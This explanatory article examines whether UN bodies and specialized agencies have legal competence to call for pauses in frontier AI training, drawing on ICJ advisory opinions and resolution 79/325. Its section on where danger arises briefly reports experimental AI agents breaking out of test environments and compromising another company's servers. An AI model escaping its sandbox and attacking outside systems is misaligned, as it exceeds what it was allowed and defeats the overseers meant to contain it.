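# Limits of international bodies' competence over national AI development and proposed pauses

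## Training pauses and the international bodies asked to consider them

An international body is an organization of states, or an organ of one, that acts under a treaty or a resolution. The United Nations General Assembly is an example, and so is the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A body's competence is its legal power to deal with a subject or to adopt a given act, and that power comes from the states that set the body up. In 2026 the competence of such bodies over artificial intelligence became a practical matter. Company heads, scientists, civil society groups and the UN Secretary-General all asked, in different words, for AI development to slow down or to come under common oversight. Yet the development itself goes on in very few countries. "The brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them, Nighat Dad, who had served on a UN panel on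 AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

### What a training pause would stop

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters. The developer's chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired result, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the largest run takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The developer then trains the model in shorter rounds to follow instructions, write code or carry out long tasks with software tools.

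A training pause, also called a moratorium here, is a suspension of training for models above a stated size or capability, either for a set time or until a stated condition is met. In the best-known request for one, an open letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The request specifies an activity, a threshold, a duration and an addressee, which most later requests do not. The threshold is its weak part, because nobody can be sure how capable a model is before its training ends. A government that wanted to enforce such a pause would need to use a proxy for capability, most likely the amount of computation, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The wording also leaves open whether further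 training of an existing model counts.

A training pause does not cover models that already exist, so their owners may keep running, selling and studying them. A limit on release, by contrast, lets a developer train any model and use it in-house, but not offer it to the public. Limits on use apply to the people and firms that use a model, and export limits restrict who abroad may buy chips or get access to the model.

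The right kind of limit depends on where the danger arises. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning tools. A ban on sale would not have applied to the agents, because they were still in testing. A training pause might not have stopped them either, unless it had begun early enough to prevent the underlying model from being trained.

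The limits also differ in who can impose them. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when asked whether her government should have an off switch to cut access to a frontier lab's models in an emergency. Emmanuel Macron argued that developers should have to accept a set of security principles before they get access to markets, dpa-AFX reported from the same summit. A state can impose either limit on its own territory, even if no frontier developer works there. Stopping a training run requires the developer's consent or the authority of a state with jurisdiction over the developer or its data centres.

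### The vocabulary of international bodies

A constituent treaty, such as the UN Charter, creates an organization and sets its purposes, organs and powers. An organ is a part of the organization with its own tasks, such as the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, or the Security Council, which has 15 members. A mandate is the task that a treaty or resolution gives to an organ, panel or meeting, including the limits on that task. In August 2025, for example, the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue on AI governance, and each has only the mandate the Assembly gave it.

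A resolution is a formal text that an organ's members adopt by vote or by consensus. It may contain a recommendation, which asks states to do something without obliging them to, or a binding decision, which creates a legal duty for the states it addresses. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ προωθούν ψήφισμα στον ΟΗΕ για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2024), a Greek report on the first AI resolution at the UN, gives the usual summary that Security Council resolutions are legally binding and General Assembly resolutions are not. This is roughly right, though the Council can also make recommendations.

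The UN Secretary-General heads the organization's staff and may urge governments to act, but he has no vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council, and his speeches are not decisions of either body. In 2026, much of what the press reported as the UN's position on slowing AI came from António Guterres himself, in the last months of a term that ends on 31 December.

### Requests for a stop

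In September 2025, the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments can make such an agreement, but the request was for prohibitions, not a general pause in training. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is AI that outthinks humans at nearly every cognitive task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public buy-in. The letter had over 50,000 signatories when CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprinted it. It names no addressee and does not specify who would judge whether the two conditions had been met.

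In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The US government has real power over several of those companies.

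On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly backed him. Two days later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to states and companies that they should mobilise "through multilateral fora" to govern frontier models, according to AFP's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. He left the choice of forum to them. On 24 September the Future of Life Institute responded to the UN's opening week with *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). In it, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, demanded that each country separately use its own law to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

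The fullest request for a stop is the joint statement of 29 September. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of signatories in its title, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories made three demands:

- Governments should declare a global moratorium at once, covering work on frontier models as well as their financing and sale, and should open talks on a binding agreement between states.
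- Companies should cease developing, deploying and selling such models.
- Investors should pause their financing and press the companies they own to stop.

This moratorium is much wider than a training pause because it would take existing frontier models off the market as well as stop new ones. It defines "frontier AI" broadly, as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, and gives no figure for size or computation. The moratorium would stay until five conditions were met: independent certification before release, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, human rights and environmental checks backed by liability, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict controls in critical sectors.

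Of the three addressees, a government can stop developers within its reach, a company can end its own training runs, and an investor can withhold money. But no single government can impose a global moratorium, and the demand does not specify which body governments should use to impose one together. The binding agreement comes closest to filling that gap, but states would still have to negotiate it. One of the five conditions refers to "internationally agreed" safety standards, so states would also have to agree on those standards before the moratorium could end.

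### Requests for an institution

Other requests concerned oversight. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its main proposal is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. The request is suitably addressed, since states are the ones who can found such an institution. The wording is cautious, though, because it asks states only to explore the idea, and the power to convene states does not include the power to instruct them.

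The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that the declaration does not outright suggest a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that 22 leaders backed it at the launch, with the United States, China, Britain and France absent, and that it is not binding and sets no thresholds. By November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it. Any institution of this kind would most need the cooperation of the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, and neither had joined at the launch.

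On 13 October, a group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published a letter with 463 signatures from 34 countries. Headlines correctly described it as a call for an international body to oversee advanced AI, but its first recommendation is for organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks. They should contain these models securely, initially by air-gapping them (cutting them off from outside networks). The second recommendation is to create an international body that would standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access and record containment failures. The third is to require developers to report security incidents to that body, which would eventually make them public.

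None of this stops training, because a developer can train a model on an isolated cluster, though training that relies on the live internet would become harder. The organisations in the first recommendation can act immediately. The second is to be carried out "in consultation with governments", but the text does not specify who would found the body, under what treaty or resolution, or whether its standards would be binding. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. If so, the case for new international institutions is weaker.

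### Guterres and the Bridgetown call

Guterres came closest to the subject of a pause at a press conference in New York on 16 September. He said that some people call for a pause and many call for guardrails. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he warned that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not solve the problem, and that if AI development should slow when risks grow too great, "we need more than good intentions". He was arguing about what a good pause would need, and did not call for one.

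Six days later, in his farewell address to the General Assembly, he asked world leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", according to Slodkowski (2026) in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*. The phrase is close to Amodei's. It includes no threshold or duration, and "pacing" covers anything from a brief delay to a long stop. He also asked leaders to advance the conditions for pacing, rather than to pace AI development itself. His audience included the heads of governments that could order a pause at home, but he proposed no specific measure for them to adopt.

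By 23 November the request had become more definite and had moved further from a pause. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes Guterres at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He called on member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent and credible oversight. At the close of the meeting he asked only that states begin discussions on one. His list of what the framework should contain included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries in putting all this into practice, but not a pause. He said governments should take the developers' warnings seriously, "not to stop innovation or spread fear".

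Guterres's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, lowered expectations before the summit. He said the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation and that the organizers planned no negotiated outcome, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems. In Bridgetown, Guterres spoke of strengthening national approaches without assuming a one-size-fits-all model, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. His call is addressed to member states, which have the power to act on it, and its deadline falls after he has left office. It would not change who makes decisions about training.

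### No draft resolution for a pause

None of these requests asks an existing international body to recommend or order a training pause. A state could make such a request quickly. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that member states may introduce resolutions in the General Assembly at any time. A government submits a draft, usually with co-sponsors. One of the Assembly's committees votes on it, and the full Assembly takes the final vote.

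By late November 2026 no state had done this for a training pause, as far as press reports show, though a draft that circulated only among diplomats could have escaped notice. The AI text that reached a vote that autumn came from Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the final vote was due in December. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), the text supports the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and Brazil, India and China voted for it. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, adds that it opposes the monopolization of AI by a few countries and corporations,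 favours wider access for developing nations and leaves out military uses. Neither account mentions a pause and, if anything, wider access seems likely to lead to more AI development in more places.

### Four questions for any proposed pause

If a government submitted a draft asking every state to suspend for six months any training run above a stated amount of computation, the answers to four questions would determine what the body could lawfully do with it.

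1. **Is the subject within the body's mandate?** The United States has disputed this for the UN's work on AI in general, and in February 2026 its representative called the new scientific panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", as AP (2026) reported.
2. **Does international law reserve the subject to each state?** Lawyers call such matters domestic jurisdiction. A training run takes place in a data centre on some state's territory, under that state's laws, while its effects may cross borders.
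3. **What act do the sponsors propose?** They may want a debate, a study, a recommendation or a binding decision, and the same six-month pause could appear in any of the four.
4. **Does the body have the power for that act?** A body may be free to discuss a subject and still have no power to issue orders about it. If it issues them anyway it acts *ultra vires*, beyond its legal powers, and the states it addresses have grounds to treat the order as void.

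## Powers an organization has only through its treaty

A state may take up any subject unless international law forbids it, but an organization of states has only attributed powers, which are those its members conferred on it expressly or by necessary implication. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) gives the modern statement of this rule. In that advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, declined to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO). An advisory opinion is the Court's reply to a legal question from a UN organ or agency. It is not binding, but government lawyers treat it as strong evidence of what the law is.

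The Court called the rule the "principle of speciality". States create an organization to promote certain common interests, and those interests limit its powers. Within those limits, the organization can act fairly freely. The Court quoted its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, which had said that a commission governing the Danube had only the functions in its statute but could exercise them fully wherever the statute did not restrict it.

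Lawyers determine whether members conferred a power by reading the constituent treaty much as they would any other. They give the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider later practice if it shows that the members agree on what the text means. The International Court of Justice added that, for this kind of treaty, the organization's objectives and its need to work effectively may also deserve special attention, and these considerations can support implied powers.

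An organization that goes beyond both its express and its implied powers acts *ultra vires*. In the WHO case, some states argued that the Court should presume the resolution that put the question to it valid because it had passed by the required majority. The Court replied that a properly conducted vote cannot cure a lack of legal power. The Court had said in its 1962 Certain Expenses opinion that each organ judges its own powers in the first place, but here it reviewed the WHO's judgment and disagreed. A resolution for a training pause could therefore be *ultra vires* even if nearly every member of an agency's assembly voted for it.

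### A power missing from the UN Charter

In September 1948, assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. In December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring an international claim against a government responsible for an injury to a UN agent. The question covered both the UN's own losses and those of the victim or the victim's heirs. The UN Charter had no provision on either kind of claim.

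The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) begins with a more basic question, whether the UN could hold legal rights of its own. The judges concluded that it could, because members had given it organs and special tasks and had promised to assist it, and it could not carry out those tasks without a legal existence separate from theirs. They then agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, since fifty-eight or more foreign ministries could not be expected to join in a claim each time a state damaged the organization.

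The victim's losses were harder, because a victim's own state normally makes such a claim. Here the judges stated the test for an implied power. The UN has a power that the Charter does not mention if the Charter confers it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". They then applied it to the facts:

- The UN has to send agents on dangerous missions.
- An agent's own state may be unable or unwilling to claim on the agent's behalf, and a stateless agent has no such state.
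- An agent who depends on a government for protection is less independent of that government, and the Charter requires independence.

The Court concluded, by eleven votes to four, that the UN could claim for the victim as well.

The Court took this test from the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Competence of the International Labour Organization to Regulate, Incidentally, the Personal Work* (1926), which let the organization propose rules that also covered an employer's own work where protecting employees called for it.

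Under the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion, the UN could bring its claim even against a state that had never joined, because fifty states, the vast majority at the time, had the power to create an organization whose existence outsiders must accept. But the power covered only injuries caused by the breach of an obligation meant to help UN agents do their work. If a state had merely broken the general rules on the treatment of foreigners, the claim belonged to the victim's government. The UN was enforcing duties that states already owed it, and the court did not imply any power to create new ones. A government that lets a large training run go ahead breaks no existing promise to the UN, so an organization that wanted to order a halt would first have to find a power to impose a duty to stop.

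Some judges thought even this went too far. Green Hackworth, dissenting, would have implied powers only from powers the treaty expressly grants, whereas the majority reasoned from the UN's functions as a whole. Anyone who claims that a broad purpose such as health or peace gives an organization power over AI training needs the majority's approach, and probably an even looser one.

### Farm workers and farm output in 1922

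Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles established the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919. Its yearly conference brings together delegates of governments, employers and workers. When the conference put farm labour on its agenda for 1921, France asked it to withdraw every agricultural item, arguing that the treaty did not specifically mention agricultural workers. The delegates reaffirmed their competence by 74 votes to 20, dropped the item on working hours, and adopted three draft conventions and seven recommendations to protect farm workers. France took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, which asked the Permanent Court for an opinion.

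The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (1922) first addressed an argument from sovereignty. Objectors said that because states had given up some of their rights when they founded the ILO, its competence should not be extended by interpretation. The Court granted that this argument might have some force, but held that the question in every case is what the treaty's terms actually mean, and it did not presume in favour of the state.

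The treaty's terms were broad. The preamble to Part XIII refers to "conditions of labour" without limiting them to any trade, and agriculture employed more than half of the world's wage-earners. The judges did not believe that the drafters had excluded the largest industry by failing to name it. The objectors relied heavily on the French words *industrie* and *industrielle*, which usually suggest manufacturing. The Court consulted the Littré and Oxford dictionaries, found a wide and a narrow sense in both languages, and chose the wide one based on the context. It added that nobody had questioned the ILO's competence over agriculture between June 1919 and October 1921, which might have decided the question had the text been ambiguous. The same objections would also have excluded shipping and fishing, which no one had proposed.

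Two judges did not concur. *Agricultural Workers* (1922), a Reuters dispatch in New Zealand's Evening Star, identified them as the French and Romanian judges.

France had also asked, through the League Council, whether the ILO could consider proposals for organising and developing methods of agricultural production. The ILO's director had told the Permanent Court of International Justice that the organization could not and had never tried to. France still wanted an authoritative ruling, and the Court gave one the same day in *Advisory Opinion No. 3* (1922).

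The judges explained the distinction with the example of a cloth factory. The ILO may promote any measure that benefits the factory's workers, but it may not take up improvements in the manufacturing process in order to increase output or make better cloth. The same distinction applies to farming. Members had founded the ILO to improve workers' conditions and had not given it the power to organise production.

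The Court accepted, however, that protecting workers from disease and injury may require the ILO to look at how a product is made. It named white phosphorus, a match ingredient that destroyed the jaws of match workers, and white lead, which poisoned painters. The ILO could consider such processes because of their effect on workers, and it could also weigh a proposed measure's effect on output before adopting it. Its competence over a process therefore depends on its reason for taking it up. A body may even promote limits on a method of production if its treaty charges it with preventing the resulting harm.

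### The WHO's question on nuclear weapons

The WHO's case depended on the same kind of distinction, with far more at stake. In May 1993 its governing assembly debated a proposal by Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico to ask the Court about nuclear weapons. Britain, the United States, France and Russia objected. Weeramantry (1996) recounts in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* that the WHO's own legal counsel advised the delegates that the health effects of the weapons fell squarely within the organization's mandate, but that neither the lawfulness of their use nor asking the Court about it did. The delegates then adopted the proposal by secret ballot, 73 votes to 40.

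The WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether, in view of the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution. The WHO is a specialized agency, an autonomous organization that works in one field and is linked to the UN by an agreement. Such an agency may ask for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly has authorized it to, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court found that the first two conditions were met and devoted most of its opinion to the third.

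The Court began with the text of the WHO's Constitution, which sets the objective of the highest possible level of health for all peoples and lists 22 functions in Article 2. None of those functions refers to the legality of a hazardous activity. The Court read them as allowing the WHO to address the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity" and to take preventive measures to protect people if the weapons were used or the activity took place.

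Legality, however, made no difference to the WHO's work. An explosion injures people in the same way whether or not it is lawful, and doctors need the same plans, studies and supplies. The WHO had relied on four of its functions, including the power to make recommendations on international health matters and a general power to take "all necessary action" towards its objective. The Court held that none of them had a sufficient connection with the question of legality.

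The WHO's resolution also invoked primary prevention, on the grounds that no health service can cope with even one nuclear explosion, so the only remedy is to prevent one. The Court answered that the WHO could take only those preventive steps that fall within its listed functions. It cited the WHO's own 1987 report on nuclear war, which had endorsed primary prevention but said that outlining the political steps was outside its task. The judges also found no implied power, because competence over the legality of using nuclear weapons was not a "necessary implication" of the WHO Constitution.

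The Court then considered the wider UN system, in which the Charter gives the UN general powers and leaves sectoral ones to the specialized agencies. An agency's responsibilities must not encroach on those of other parts of the system, and the use of force and disarmament belong to the UN. If an agency could examine the legality of a weapon because the weapon affected its objectives, the term "specialized agency" would mean almost nothing. The WHO's past practice did not support its request either. Its earlier resolutions had dealt with health effects and never with legality, and one contested resolution could not prove that the members agreed on a wider reading. The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that it could not give the opinion.

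On the same day, the International Court of Justice answered a similar question from the General Assembly in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Assembly put "any legal question" to the Court, without the condition that binds the agencies and that had blocked the WHO's request.

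The Court found that a state that used nuclear weapons, or threatened to, would usually violate the law of armed conflict, but it reached no definite conclusion on an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), the judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote decided it. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, broadly accepted the general rule but objected to the part on self-defence. The Court could therefore rule on the subject, but whether it would do so depended on who had asked.

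### The dissenters' case

Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma voted against the refusal. Weeramantry argued that the majority had misread the question. The WHO had asked only about the use of nuclear weapons in armed conflict, not threats to use them, and about states' obligations on health, the environment and under the WHO Constitution. He thought an agency could hardly step outside its field by asking what its own founding treaty required of its members. In his view, the WHO needed to know the law to plan, because it would have to organise medical aid after a nuclear attack, including in neutral countries. He also rejected the idea that agencies have strictly separate fields, since their work constantly overlaps. He warned that the refusal, the Court's first to a UN organ or agency, might deter others from requesting opinions.

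*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (Koroma, 1996) relied more on the facts. WHO studies before the Court estimated that nuclear weapons could kill between one million and one billion people, depending on the attack. About 80 per cent of physicians, nurses and other health workers would be killed or injured. Koroma argued that if treatment is hopeless, prevention is the only health measure left, and that to say it lay outside the WHO's activities "borders on the unreal".

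The dissenters are most persuasive on the WHO Constitution. The legal counsel himself had told the delegates that they could consider whether using nuclear weapons would violate it. The majority answered that the WHO may not seek an interpretation of its Constitution on matters outside its functions, but this assumes the point in dispute. The dissenters are less convincing on prevention. Koroma shows that the WHO had every reason to want nuclear war prevented, but that does not mean its members gave it the job of preventing nuclear war by every means. Still, the WHO had asked only for a court's opinion and did not propose to tell any state to disarm or to stop anything.

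### Five agencies and a training pause

Suppose that the ILO, the WHO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization (UNESCO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) each considered the draft for a six-month pause described earlier. Each could study what AI does within its own field, but it would be much harder for any of them to find authority for the pause in its treaty.

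| Body | Field under its treaty | Effects of AI it could study | Could it call for the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Conditions of labour | Job losses, surveillance at work, harm to people who label training data | Probably not, though unemployment gives it an argument |
| WHO | Health | Faulty diagnoses, effects on mental health, help with making pathogens | No, but a narrower pause is arguable |
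| UNESCO | Collaboration through education, science and culture | Changes in schooling, research and cultural life | Doubtful, but it has the best case of the five |
| ITU | Telecommunications | Network traffic, technical standards, use of radio spectrum | No |
| IAEA | Atomic energy | AI in reactor control and nuclear security | No |

The 1922 opinions apply almost directly to the ILO. A training run is a method of production, and the ILO's members did not give it authority over production. But the 1919 preamble mentions preventing unemployment, and the members have since widened the organization's aims. In 1944 they adopted the Declaration of Philadelphia, now part of the ILO's constitution, which lets the ILO examine economic and financial policies for their effect on social justice. It could therefore discuss the economics of AI more freely than the 1922 judges would have allowed. A call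 for a pause would still fit its task poorly, because employers can replace workers with models that already exist. Rules on dismissal or retraining would fit much better. If labelling violent material made workers ill, the white phosphorus example would support limits on that work, which is a small part of training.

The WHO could rely on its power to make recommendations on health matters, and it does sometimes act against the causes of disease, as when its members adopted a convention in 2003 to reduce tobacco use. A recommendation to suspend training on data that helps people design pathogens, until laboratories have tested the safeguards, would have a clear link to health. The general six-month pause would lack that link because it would apply equally to a model for writing software, and most of the reasons for it, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, are not medical.

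UNESCO's claim to competence over a pause rests on its role in science. Training a new kind of model is partly research, and UNESCO has opposed a line of research before. Its 1997 declaration on the human genome states that the reproductive cloning of human beings shall not be permitted. Its members also adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, so it has some practice in the field. However, most frontier training is product development by companies, and the strongest grounds for a pause concern security. UNESCO's constitution says the organization contributes to peace and security through education, science and culture.

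The ITU and the IAEA are easier cases. The ITU could set standards for the links between data centres, but the computation inside them is not telecommunication. The IAEA has its own agreement with the UN and is not a specialized agency in the Charter's sense. It has asked Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, but enrichment is at the core of its field. Buying electricity from a reactor does not make a data centre's computation an atomic matter.

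### Whether a pause is a necessary means

Supporters of a pause might reply that agencies have an implied power to call for one. They might argue that uncontrolled AI could cause mass unemployment, epidemics or the collapse of communications, so no agency can achieve its purpose unless training stops.

The WHO made a stronger version of this argument in 1996 and lost. It had an express power to take all necessary action towards its objective, so it had little need to rely on an implied one, and its evidence that treatment would fail was about as strong as such evidence can be. The factual case for a training pause is more contested, since people disagree about whether the danger comes from training, release or use.

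The reply also gets the test wrong. In 1949 the International Court of Justice asked what was essential to the performance of the UN's duties, which is a narrower test than what would advance its purposes. War, poverty and bad roads all damage health, but that does not give the WHO power over armies, taxes or highways. The UN also had poor alternatives to bringing its own claim in 1949, since the victim's government might well refuse to bring one. In the case of a pause, an agency can publish its findings and leave the decision to governments or to the General Assembly, which has general powers. If the reply were sound, all five agencies would hold the same power over the same data centres, which is close to the result the Court rejected when it asked what "specialized agency" would then mean.

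Part of the Court's 1996 reasoning applies less well to AI. The Court could say that disarmament belonged to the UN, whereas no part of the UN system has an exclusive claim to AI. An agency that called for a pause would therefore be less open to the charge of encroachment, but it would still have to point to a function in its own treaty.

Members can supply that function by amending the treaty, or by applying it in a new way for long enough, and with little enough dissent, to show that they agree on a wider reading. Article 2 of the WHO Constitution also lets the organization propose conventions and perform the duties they assign to it, if those duties are consistent with its objective. If states agreed to a convention on AI and dangerous pathogens, it could give the WHO a role in deciding when a certain kind of AI training should stop.

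## What today's AI bodies are allowed to do

These five agencies' treaties predate frontier models, but since 2024 governments have also adopted texts specifically about AI. General Assembly resolution 79/325 has the widest membership, all 193 UN members, but gives its two bodies very little power. The EU's AI Act covers 27 countries and lets one institution take a model off the market.

### The UN's scientific panel

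The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. A year earlier, the Assembly had agreed in principle to set up both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy.

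The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. All must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgment.

The Panel's task is to synthesize and analyse "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives them no right to obtain documents from a developer, test a model or enter a data centre. They therefore have no means of getting a company's private findings about an unreleased model.

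The Panel issues one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule. Its scientists calculate how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below a given level, but they do not tell governments to cut emissions. By analogy, the AI panel could report that dangerous capabilities tend to appear above a certain amount of computation, or estimate how much testing evaluators could complete in six months. It could also compare a pause with other measures, but it could not write that governments should adopt a pause.

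Resolution 79/325 also leaves the powers of other UN bodies unchanged. It encourages the specialized agencies to take the Panel's work into account "within their respective mandates and resources", and only for building countries' AI capacity. A Panel report on AI and pathogens would give the WHO better evidence but would not add to the functions set out in its constitution.

### The exclusion of military AI

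The preamble limits the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. In the June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the clause covered only the resolution, which "focuses on" non-military AI. The United Nations draft of 17 July extended the limit to the activities of both bodies, and the Assembly kept that version.

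The limit is hard to apply to frontier models, because a developer can sell the same model to a bank and to a defence ministry. The Panel can presumably study such a model's civilian uses and the general risks of training it. A model that a state trains for its own armed forces falls entirely outside the Panel's scope. If a pause were ever based on the Panel's evidence, that evidence would not cover military training runs.

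The Assembly itself has no such limit. It deals with military AI through its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. It also adopted a text on military AI in general, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, which led only to informal exchanges between states in Geneva. Both votes appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia voted against both texts.

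### What a Dialogue session can produce

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event. The resolution scheduled the 2026 session for Geneva, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the 2027 session for New York. Governments attend with companies, researchers and civil society groups. They hear the Panel's report and discuss topics including safe, secure and trustworthy AI, human rights, human oversight and open-source models.

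The word "including" introduces that list, so other topics are possible, and a minister could use a session to propose a training pause. But the session has no procedure for adopting the proposal. It normally produces a summary that the two Co-Chairs draft on their own responsibility. Governments do not negotiate or vote on the summary, so a sentence in it about a pause would show little more than that somebody had raised the idea.

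The Co-Chairs of the 2027 session are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This is the only point in the mandate at which states have to settle on common wording. The result will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Governments could agree, for example, that states should be able to slow training when risks grow too great. But the word "agree" suggests consensus, which would let a single government block such a statement. The text would also have no legal force and would serve only as an input to later talks.

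The Assembly may decide at the same review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The resolution sets no end date for either and does not specify what happens if the Assembly takes no decision. Governments that want the Panel to make recommendations could try to delete "non-prescriptive" then, while those that dislike the Panel could try to close it, though its members' terms run until February 2029.

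### The American objection

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Delegates were voting on 40 names, not on the UN's competence over AI, so the result is limited evidence of their views on that competence. Ukraine, for example, abstained because one of the 40 was a Russian expert. Still, a government that thought the whole exercise unlawful could have joined the two that voted no.

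According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative objected to both the Panel and the Dialogue. She urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. AP identified her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and quoted her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

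Lovelace's phrase "mandate and competence" combines two complaints. The complaint about competence, that the Assembly had no power to create such bodies, conflicts with the UN Charter. Article 13 requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation in economic, social, educational, health and human rights matters, and Article 22 allows it to set up subsidiary organs. A panel that summarizes research and a yearly meeting fit comfortably within those two articles, so the Assembly needed no implied power to create them. The complaint about mandate is weak because the Panel had no members until that afternoon and could hardly have exceeded its mandate before then.

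"Regulate" and "dictate" do not match the text of resolution 79/325 either, because neither body can adopt rules or give anyone instructions. Lovelace's own list of core missions also includes human rights, one of the Dialogue's listed topics.

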